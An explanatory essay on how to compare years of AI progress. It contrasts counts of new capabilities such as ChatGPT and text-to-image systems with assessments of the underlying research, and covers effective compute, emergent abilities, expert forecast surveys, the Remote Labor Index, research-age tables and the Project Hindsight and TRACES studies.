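# Measuring AI progress: counting new capabilities or assessing the research beneath them

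## What does it mean to say that one year of AI saw more progress than another?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what AI systems can do and in the knowledge people use to build them. People who compare one year or decade of AI with another usually consider only one of these. Some make a capability count, a tally of the abilities AI gained in a period. Others assess the research behind those abilities, much of which is older than the products that made it visible. The two approaches can rank the same years in opposite orders.

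Whether 2022 saw more AI progress than 2017 depends on whether one counts new capabilities or assesses the research beneath them. In 2022 the public got text-to-image systems such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which turn a written description into a picture, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which holds a conversation in writing. Few years look better on a count of new capabilities. But ChatGPT and parts of many of the image systems use the transformer, a design for a neural network, which is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Eight researchers working at Google published the design in June 2017. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) applied it to translating English into German and French. The general public saw nothing that year to compare with ChatGPT, but judged by research, 2017 has a good claim to be the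 bigger year.

### Basic terms

A capability is something an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability, and the level chosen can change the year in which the capability is said to have arrived. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it warned that the system sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but wrong answers, and that slightly rewording a question could turn a failure into a correct reply. Someone can date question-answering to 2022 or earlier if answers only need to be right often, but will pick a later year if they need to be right 99 times in 100.

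Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Vaswani's team used a standard translation test scored by BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. Their larger transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, over 2 points above the previous best. Frontier models are the most capable models that exist at a given date, whether or not the public can use them.

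Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The larger transformer of 2017 took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight graphics chips performed in three and a half days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That upper limit is about four million times the 2017 figure.

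Language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of general text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Post-training then prepares it to perform tasks, reason and behave properly. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), this two-stage practice became dominant around 2018, when most of the best language systems already used transformers.

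Pretraining loss is the model's average error at prediction. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first token that actually came, p₂ to the next and so on through N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and lower is better. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e^L when the logarithms are natural ones. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Good prediction is also good compression, since a token that the model expected takes few bits to store. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, builds on this equivalence. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge body of data.

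Pretraining loss does not reflect any later training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from rewards to solve science problems, write code or behave helpfully. ChatGPT is an early example of post-training. OpenAI's trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained a language model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, and the chatbot learned to produce replies that the second model scored highly. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were nevertheless 127 and 149, and much of the difference came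 from reinforcement learning.

The last basic term is software progress. An essay by Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, defines it as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. Many writers call it algorithmic progress, but that name leaves out the data. The transformer paper contains an early measurement of it. On the German test, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 after about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks of an older kind, scored 26.36 after 7.7 × 10^19, about 23 times as much. On the French test, the smaller transformer scored below the earlier systems, but the larger one beat them with about a fiftieth of the compute of the best. So the efficiency gain from even one invention varies with the task and the size of the models compared.

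### The research stock and the yearly addition

The research stock is all the methods and knowledge available at a date. Each year's research adds to it:

S(t) = S(t−1) + R(t)

where S(t) is the stock at the end of year t and R(t) is what researchers added during the year. Researchers seldom lose a method once they have it, so the stock is nearly always at its highest in the latest year. It is therefore true, and tells us very little, that 2022 had more research behind it than 2017. To compare the two as years of research, one has to set R(2022) against R(2017).

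A new product draws on the whole stock, including parts that are many years old. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions, apart from slight differences in data collection. When ChatGPT was released in 2022, the transformer was five years old, and pretraining a model and then adapting it to a task had been normal practice for about four years. The release is therefore good evidence that S(2022) was large, but weak evidence about R(2022).

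A year can also add a lot to one part of the stock and little to another. OpenAI's published losses show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 lay almost entirely in post-training and in reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Judged by pretraining alone, OpenAI made little progress in these years, although users gained a great deal. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not be corrected for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, which would affect comparisons between older and newer models.

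### Four dates for one capability

Even when we separate the existing stock from what a year added, it may be unclear which year a capability belongs to. Publishing the idea, getting it to work for the first time, scaling it up, and making it available to the public may happen years apart.

The idea for the transformer and its first working result were published together in June 2017, in a paper that proposed the design and reported its translation scores. For ChatGPT, the scaling-up ended in early 2022, when OpenAI finished training the underlying GPT-3.5 model, and public use began that November. The idea behind ChatGPT is harder to date because the chatbot combines several ideas, including the transformer, large-scale pretraining and the use of human rankings. Counting from each one gives a different delay.

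Long gaps between invention and public use are older than modern AI. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, compares the chatbot's release to the web browser. Browsers existed by 1990, but most people discovered the internet only after Netscape Navigator appeared in 1994. A historian of computing could defend either year as the arrival of the web, as long as they dated other inventions by the same rule.

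The gap between scaling-up and public use now affects the frontier. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed results for three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November of that year. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The November model counts toward 2026 if models are dated by when they first existed, but if they are dated by public access, it counts toward the year Anthropic releases it, or not at all if the company never does.

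### Effective compute and a two-year example

Research and computing power both raise capability, and there is a standard way to put them on one scale, which Epoch AI sets out. For a given method, capability rises with training compute, and on a graph with compute on a logarithmic axis one can draw the relationship as a line. A better method shifts the line to the left, because each level of capability now takes less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one. Call this factor A, for software efficiency, and let it equal 1 for some reference method. With K for training compute, effective compute is

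E = A × K

and taking logarithms gives

log E = log A + log K

In this model, capability depends only on E. An AI model trained with 10^24 FLOP using a method five times as efficient as the reference method should perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP using the reference method.

Suppose a laboratory has a public model that took 10^24 FLOP to train with the reference method. In year 1, its researchers make training ten times more efficient, but the laboratory releases nothing. In year 2, they find no new method, but the laboratory uses ten times the compute and releases the resulting model. A tenfold efficiency gain in a year is plausible. The Epoch AI essay, which gives a personal view and not the group's, offers a guess that real software progress is also about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50 times.

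| | Start | End of year 1 | End of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Training compute K (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Effective compute E within the laboratory's reach | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Effective compute of the public model | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^26 |

A capability count assigns all the progress to year 2, because users saw no change in year 1. A measure of research assigns it all to year 1, because A did not change after that. The effective compute available to the laboratory grew tenfold in each year, so that measure splits the progress evenly.

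Asking which year caused the release does not help much. With only the new method or only year 2's bigger budget, effective compute would have reached 10^25. If some ability, such as writing a working program from a description, appears only at 5 × 10^25, then neither year's contribution would have produced it alone, and any division of the credit between them is a convention.

The equation simplifies by treating A as the same number at every scale. Some methods save more compute the more of it a laboratory uses. With such a method, year 2's larger compute budget would also raise A, and year 1's discovery would become more valuable without anyone learning anything new. Epoch AI also gives the case of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation makes it possible to match the larger model with little compute, but it does not let a laboratory that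 has already trained the larger model surpass it with the same compute, whereas a true rise in effective compute should. Laboratories also use different methods, so no single A applies to the whole field at a given date.

The steps from 10^24 to 10^25 and from 10^25 to 10^26 are both tenfold increases in effective compute, but they may add very different amounts to what the models can do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that to call one advance bigger than another, we need a scale on which every unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and that AI capability has no such scale. If Lewis is right, the model can show that effective compute grew equally in two years, but it doesn't follow that AI improved equally in both.

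### Three questions behind one word

Much of the disagreement about how much progress a year saw arises because people are answering different questions. Some ask what people can now do, which depends on public access and reliability, and 2022 does very well by that measure. Others ask what researchers now know. Product release dates matter little for that question, and 2017 looks much stronger.

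People who want to forecast AI usually also want to know how fast the next gains will come, and the progress users saw in a given year can be a poor guide to this. At the end of year 1 in the example, the laboratory has a tenfold gain that it has not yet used, and the public has seen nothing. At the end of year 2 the public is impressed, but the laboratory made no discoveries that year, and unless it makes one it can advance further only by using more compute.

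Different measures of speed can also point to different periods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which are largely a product of post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a separate speed-up in pretraining. OpenAI's loss, which the company measured on its own code, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

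Some proposed measures track the process of research instead of its results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of AI research and development that AI performs, and how a laboratory divides its compute among uses. AI's share of the research could rise sharply in a year when the laboratory released no model and published no paper.

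## Does counting new capabilities show which years were big?

A capability count can show that an unusual number of new tools reached the public in a given year, as happened in 2022. It is much less useful for ranking years by how far AI advanced, because the total depends on choices that reasonable people make differently. Some counts come from year-end reviews, whose writers pick the items afterward, and others from milestone lists, whose writers name abilities in advance and wait to see when AI reaches them.

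### The choices behind a count of 2022

Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, published a typical year-end review, *Biggest AI Headlines in 2022*, on December 14, 2022. The review named generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or pictures, as the year's biggest advance, and listed five products. Google launched its image generator Imagen privately in May. Midjourney opened to the public in July, Stable Diffusion in August and DALL-E 2 in September. ChatGPT had been open for two weeks when the review came out.

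The number of new capabilities on this list depends on what counts as one. The list has five products but only two abilities, making pictures and holding a conversation. It may have no abilities that were new. OpenAI's first DALL-E was already drawing avocado armchairs in 2021, and Google's language model LaMDA could hold a conversation months before ChatGPT appeared, when a Google engineer claimed it had a soul. Abilities can also be divided more finely, as in an expert survey described below, where judges credited ChatGPT alone with five milestones.

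The count also depends on how reliably AI must perform a task before a milestone is considered reached. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded 32 milestones from that survey by whether and when AI had reached them, and called the exercise hard and subjective. One table in the essay dates human-level transcription of speech in varied accents to 2022, while a later table marks it as not yet reached. The tables also disagree about building a 3D model of a scene from a video, so the total reached is 11 in the first table and nine in the later one. Software had been transcribing speech for years, but it was unclear whether it did so as well as a person. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, sets a stricter standard by requiring a household robot to do the laundry consistently in several homes that its makers have never seen.

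A count also needs a rule for excluding flukes. In 1984 a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page collection of stories, aphorisms and poems attributed to a program called Racter. If the milestone is the first published fiction by a computer, AI reached it in 1984. But Second Thoughts points out that Racter was a simple special-purpose program, and that the book was probably published only because its author was unusual. Waiting for several successes in different areas, as the essay recommends for scientific discoveries, would exclude such cases, but it would also give every capability a later date, including those that were real from the start.

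A capability can be hard to assign to a year even when nobody doubts that it exists. DeepMind launched AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in 2020. Stanford HAI put it in the 2022 review because researchers used it that year to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, almost all those known. A count could therefore list AlphaFold under the year it first existed or the year of its large-scale use. Imagen existed in May 2022, but a count of what the public could use would leave it out of that year.

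Even with an agreed list, a plain count gives every milestone the same weight. The milestones that Alexander graded include both beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds and proving new theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Weighting each milestone by how long experts expected it to take would not fix this, because the weights would be mostly noise. In 2016 experts gave median dates of 2020 for Angry Birds and 2066 for the theorems, but AI had still not won at Angry Birds in 2023 and was proving new theorems by 2026. Alexander found that experts' 2022 forecasts of which tasks AI would solve soonest had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the tasks it did solve.

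Standards also change over time. Second Thoughts describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to need intelligence, a program passes it, and people who understand the program then decide that the test never needed intelligence. This happened with chess. A reviewer looking back may leave out achievements that seemed enormous in their own year, which biases the count toward recent ones.

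Counting new capabilities leaves out some research. The Stanford review mentions FlashAttention, a method that made transformers such as GPT run up to three times faster without approximating the calculation. It isn't counted, because the models could already do the same things more slowly.

### How steady improvement produces sudden arrivals

An ability joins the list when it passes a bar, so an AI system can improve steadily for years and then appear to gain the ability all at once. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which have to go right, and the system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task with probability

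P = p^n

| Reliability per step | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When a system's reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, a test of single steps shows a gain of nine percentage points. A test of whole ten-step tasks shows a gain of 55 points, from 35% to 90%, which looks like a new ability. To complete an n-step task with probability T, a system needs a reliability per step of T^(1/n). For ten steps, that is about 93% for a 50% success rate and 99.9% for a 99% success rate.

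If errors fell tenfold every year, AI would seem to master the ten-step task one year and the hundred-step task the next. People would disagree about which year was the breakthrough, depending on how long their tasks were, even though errors fell by the same factor in both. Real systems don't fit the formula exactly, because mistakes come in clusters and because agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) can often find and fix their own errors.

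Researchers argued over a version of this effect in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if smaller models lack them and larger models have them. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on sums of numbers with a few digits until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. If many abilities behaved like this, nobody could predict them by studying smaller models.

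Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring produced most of these jumps. The arithmetic test, much like the ten-step task, gave credit only when every digit was right. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

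Later results suggest that scoring is not the whole explanation. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when scoring gave partial credit. The jump matters for a capability count whatever its cause, because someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from a nearly correct one. Usefulness can therefore rise suddenly even when the underlying ability grew smoothly.

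### Milestones that experts dated in advance

The best-known milestone list comes from AI Impacts, a research group that in 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the last two rounds, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked respondents when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task would be feasible. The other half gave the chance for fixed future years, and their forecasts were systematically later. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

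Defining milestones by feasibility avoids penalizing experts for what laboratories choose to build, but makes some forecasts hard to check. A laboratory with billions of dollars might have been able to build a champion Angry Birds player years ago but never tried. The lack of a champion would then reflect the laboratory's priorities and be little evidence of what AI could do.

The 2016 forecasts looked impressive at first. The 352 experts gave a median date of 2023 for AI writing a high-school history essay, the year Alexander says it happened. By his count, the experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI progressed more slowly than expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

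The 2022 round went much worse. It closed on August 3, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later. The judges ruled that ChatGPT met five milestones that no AI had met when the survey ran.

| Milestone met by ChatGPT | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sort lists much longer than any seen in training | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert, where a web search would find the answer | 2021 | 2026–27 |
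| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 |

The experts surveyed in 2022 also gave a future date for something AI seemed to have done already. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the experts expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker only in 2027. Some may have thought they had misunderstood a question about something already done, but that would not explain their forecasts for the five ChatGPT milestones. Alexander suggests that respondents partly chose a distance that sounded reasonable, such as five or ten years, whatever the current date. Across the whole list, the typical forecast moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. If Alexander is right, some of the accuracy of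 the 2016 forecasts was luck.

In 2023, with ChatGPT in public use, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast dates for the 32 repeated tasks had moved earlier by only one year on average. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

A list fixed in advance is much better than a year-end review because nobody can choose the items to suit the result. These surveys show that late 2022 brought more new capabilities than AI researchers had expected. That is useful evidence, but part of the surprise came from poor forecasting, and progress can exceed a bad forecast even in an ordinary year.

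Forecasts of benchmark scores leave less room for argument about whether AI has met them. In mid-2021, forecasters with strong records predicted the best scores of June 2022 on two tests. Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected about 13% on MATH, a set of contest problems for strong high-school students, and the result was 50%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Researchers could therefore measure an unexpectedly large advance in language models months before the public could use ChatGPT.

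### Progress that most users miss

People who followed the research closely disagreed with the public even about which month of 2022 mattered. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users estimate when an AI will pass a set of tests that includes a college entrance exam. Alexander notes that their estimated date moved sharply earlier around April 2022 and hardly changed after ChatGPT or GPT-4. Most commenters credited a Google paper on a language model called PaLM. PaLM showed that adding computing power still worked, though it used no great new idea. Most year-end reviews would give it a small entry, if any.

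By 2024 the gap between perceived and measured progress was wider. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025), an essay for TIME, described headlines about a slowdown that appeared around the time OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. Many people felt that chatbots had barely improved since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Meanwhile, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real problems in open-source software, had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. In mid-2023 the best model did little better than chance on the hardest set of a test of PhD-level science questions, and in September 2024 OpenAI's o1 became the first to outscore human experts.

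Few people noticed the improvements of 2024, because few fix open-source software or answer graduate science questions. Lovely attributes much of the gain in programming to better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task, and ordinary chatbot users don't see this. Lovely also concedes that the year's improvements may have been a smaller leap overall than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. There is strong evidence that AI kept improving in 2024, but weaker evidence on how that year compares with 2022 or 2023.

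### Was 2025 more impressive than useful?

One view of 2025 is that AI became much more impressive but not proportionally more useful. On this view, models improved a lot at what laboratories had trained them to do, such as coding, reading images and passing benchmarks, and much less at everything else. Distinct new abilities seemed to arrive more slowly than in 2024, even though scales that combine many benchmarks were rising as fast as ever. Some programmers thought this view greatly understated how much their own work had changed. As with the ten-step task, a small improvement can matter a lot, because a tool that takes more time than it saves is useless, but people may use it all day once it saves slightly more than it takes.

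Paid work is a more direct test of usefulness. The Remote Labor Index has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. Human judges compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

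When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a score of 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) put the best score at 16.1% that July.

This capability count is careful because it records work that a client could use and keeps the projects the same from one model to the next. Second Thoughts had proposed tracking the share of jobs on freelance marketplaces that AI can do alone, but noted that once AI can do the easier jobs, people stop posting them, so AI's share of the remaining jobs stays low however good it becomes. A fixed set of projects avoids this problem.

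Part of the gain over 2.5% came from the test set-up rather than the model. For the Fable 5 test, the Center for AI Safety used stronger agent software, allowed up to 24 hours and $150 per project, and added a second agent that criticized the work and sent it back for revision.

The index also gives no partial credit for a project. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier AI attempts, but its prongs were still too crude for professional work, so the score did not reflect the improvement.

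The 2.5% is poor evidence that little happened in 2025, though it fits the unenthusiastic verdict on that year, since models that did brilliantly on exams could complete almost none of the projects. Improvements in 2025 may have brought many projects most of the way to an acceptable standard without raising the score. The count of accepted projects would then rise in 2026, just as it would if most of the improvement had come that year.

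A model can improve at difficult work without most users noticing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as a model for the hardest technical problems, with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks, but judges that for most everyday purposes it is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with emails could try both and reasonably conclude that they are equally good.

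High scores would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs, either. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

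## How old is the research behind a new capability?

The published methods behind the image generators and chatbots of 2022 were mostly between a few months and eight years old when the products appeared. But both also depend on a training method from the 1980s, and including it gives a much higher figure. Two US government agencies disagreed in a similar way in the 1960s about how far back to trace the research behind missiles and video recorders. Dating the research also doesn't settle how much credit each year deserves, because an idea and the computing power to use it may each be worth little without the other.

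### Text-to-image systems

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, proposed the diffusion model, the method behind the best-known image generators of 2022. They took the idea from statistical physics. A diffusion process slowly destroys a picture by adding random noise, and a neural network learns to undo the damage one step at a time. For pictures, the state at step t is

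x_t = √(1 − β_t) × x_(t−1) + √β_t × ε

where ε is fresh random noise and β_t is a small number that sets how much of it to add. After enough steps almost nothing of the picture remains. A network that has learned the reverse process can start from pure noise and finish with a picture that nobody has seen before.

The first diffusion results were small images and textures, and for several years most researchers preferred a rival method. In June 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made diffusion practical. They trained a network to predict the noise that had been added to an image, scoring it by the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. Their models generated convincing images of faces and bedrooms, but didn't accept text prompts.

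OpenAI's CLIP, announced in January 2021, linked pictures to language. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, turned a caption into CLIP's numbers for a suitable picture, then used diffusion to draw the picture.

Stable Diffusion also used part of CLIP, but combined it with latent diffusion, which Robin Rombach and colleagues posted in December 2021 and presented at a conference the next June. Latent diffusion adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the picture. A color picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and Stable Diffusion's compressed version contains 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. This reduced the computation enough for the system to run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

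Stable Diffusion was released seven years and five months after the first diffusion paper. For more than five of those years, diffusion did not work well enough to build a product on. Most of that time was therefore spent developing the idea into a good method, with only a little spent bringing it to the public.

### Conversational systems

Nearly all modern neural networks learn by backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986. The method works backward through a network to calculate how much each of its numbers contributed to an error, and training then changes every number slightly to reduce the error. Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the main calculation in 1970, so the method's age is open to argument.

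In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and can retain information over long stretches. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention in September 2014. Before writing each new word, their translation system gave every word of the original sentence a weight, and it drew most on those with the highest weights. The transformer, published in 2017, kept attention but dropped the item-by-item reading, so chips could process all the words of a training text at once.

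ChatGPT doesn't contain an LSTM, so a list of its parts would leave the LSTM out. But a history of how researchers reached the transformer would include it, because Bahdanau's team invented attention to improve a network of the same general type.

The idea of learning from human preferences came from a different field. Paul Christiano and colleagues posted their paper on June 12, 2017, the same day that the transformer paper appeared. They showed people pairs of short clips of an AI's behavior and asked which was better. From the answers they fitted a score r for each clip, assuming that

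P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

and the AI then learned to behave in ways that scored highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The experiments used simulated robots and video games, not text, but OpenAI later applied the same approach to rank a chatbot's replies.

OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) was a transformer with 175 billion parameters that could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. Its design was nearly the same as its predecessor's, and it differed mainly in size and training compute. In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, which it made by training GPT-3 further using human rankings of answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

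### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have a shorter recent history. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large language models solved many more math problems when the prompt included examples with step-by-step solutions. Two months later, Eric Zelikman and colleagues described a way to train a model on the reasoning it had written in attempts that reached the right answer. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

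OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, but it did not publish the details of the training, so it is unclear how much the training drew on Zelikman's method. Reinforcement learning is also much older than either paper from 2022. Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, published a basic way of training networks from rewards in 1992.

| Capability and public release | Step | First published | Age at release |
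|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image (Stable Diffusion, August 2022) | Diffusion models | March 2015 | 7 years 5 months |
| | Practical diffusion | June 2020 | 2 years 2 months |
| | CLIP | January 2021 | 1 year 7 months |
| | Latent diffusion | December 2021 | 8 months |
| | DALL-E 2 (a parallel system) | April 2022 | 4 months |
| Conversation (ChatGPT, November 2022) | Backpropagation | October 1986 | 36 years 1 month |
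| | LSTM | November 1997 | 25 years |
| | Attention | September 2014 | 8 years 2 months |
| | Transformer | June 2017 | 5 years 5 months |
| | Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | 5 years 5 months |
| | GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2 years 6 months |
| | InstructGPT | January 2022 | 10 months |
| Reasoning (o1-preview, September 2024) | Training networks from rewards | 1992 | about 32 years |
| | Written-out reasoning | January 2022 | 2 years 8 months |
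| | Training on successful reasoning | March 2022 | 2 years 6 months |

The average age of the seven steps behind ChatGPT is 11.9 years. Excluding steps more than ten years old lowers the average to 4.5 years, and excluding those more than five years old lowers it to 1.7. The average for the text-to-image list is only 2.4 years because the list starts in 2015. Diffusion models also learn by backpropagation, and adding that one step raises the average to 8 years.

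### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its spending on research had paid off. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of specialists compared each with the older equipment it replaced, listed what was technically new, and traced each novelty back to the "events" that produced it. An event was a new idea together with the work that first tested it.

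The teams documented 710 events, which the project estimated to be a third to a half of what a fuller search might have found. They looked only at work done after 1945 and usually spent about three months on a system. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only two events, or 0.3%, came from undirected basic research, which is done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. Basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

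The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) reached the opposite conclusion. It traced the events behind five innovations, going back as far as the 1850s: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique for studying unstable molecules). About 70% of the events were "nonmission" research, done without special regard for any application, and all five innovations started from such research.

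| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Sample | 20 military systems, 710 events | 5 innovations, mostly civilian |
| Earliest events | After 1945 | 1850s |
| Starting point | What was new since the previous system | Everything that led to the innovation |
| Share from research with no application in view | 0.3% | About 70% |

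The time window is the usual explanation for the difference. Kostoff (1995), in *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, argues that searching back only two decades hides the contribution of basic research. He reads the evidence as showing that research with a practical mission peaks about ten years before an innovation, and nonmission research about 30 years before. Tracing the earliest important events may require going back eight or nine decades.

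But the window cannot explain most of the gap. In the TRACES data, 70% of the nonmission events had happened by 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Nonmission events made up 70 of every 100 events overall. If TRACES had left out everything before the 20-year mark, 21 of those 70 would remain, along with 19 to 30 of the other 30, depending on how recent the development work was. The nonmission share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%, which is still more than a hundred times Hindsight's figure.

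Definitions must account for some of the remaining difference between Hindsight and TRACES. Hindsight did not count basic research as undirected if it clearly belonged to a larger program run by an agency with a practical mission. TRACES classified research by its purpose, and the team for each innovation made its own judgments. Hindsight could therefore count a physicist's curiosity-driven experiment within a defense program as directed research, while TRACES could count it as nonmission research.

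The results also depend heavily on which innovations a study chooses. Hindsight compared each weapon with its predecessor, so it left out any science already used in the earlier one and came closer to measuring what recent work had added. Improving an existing missile may need little new basic science even if missiles as a whole need a lot. TRACES chose innovations that had been new in kind, so it came closer to measuring what the whole stock of research had contributed.

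The two teams would have given different but correct accounts of ChatGPT in the same way. A Hindsight team would have compared it with InstructGPT, its close predecessor, and found few new ideas, while a TRACES team would have gone back to backpropagation and probably to the calculus it depends on.

Neither study was a neutral test, since each agency found support for the kind of research it funded. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using unscientific studies to discredit Hindsight in advance. Hindsight's results partly support its use of a short window. Events became rarer toward the start of the period, whereas they should have become more common if an important cluster had occurred just before 1945. The decline is weaker evidence against much older contributions, because a trace can contain gaps of many years, as the one for magnetic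 ferrites did.

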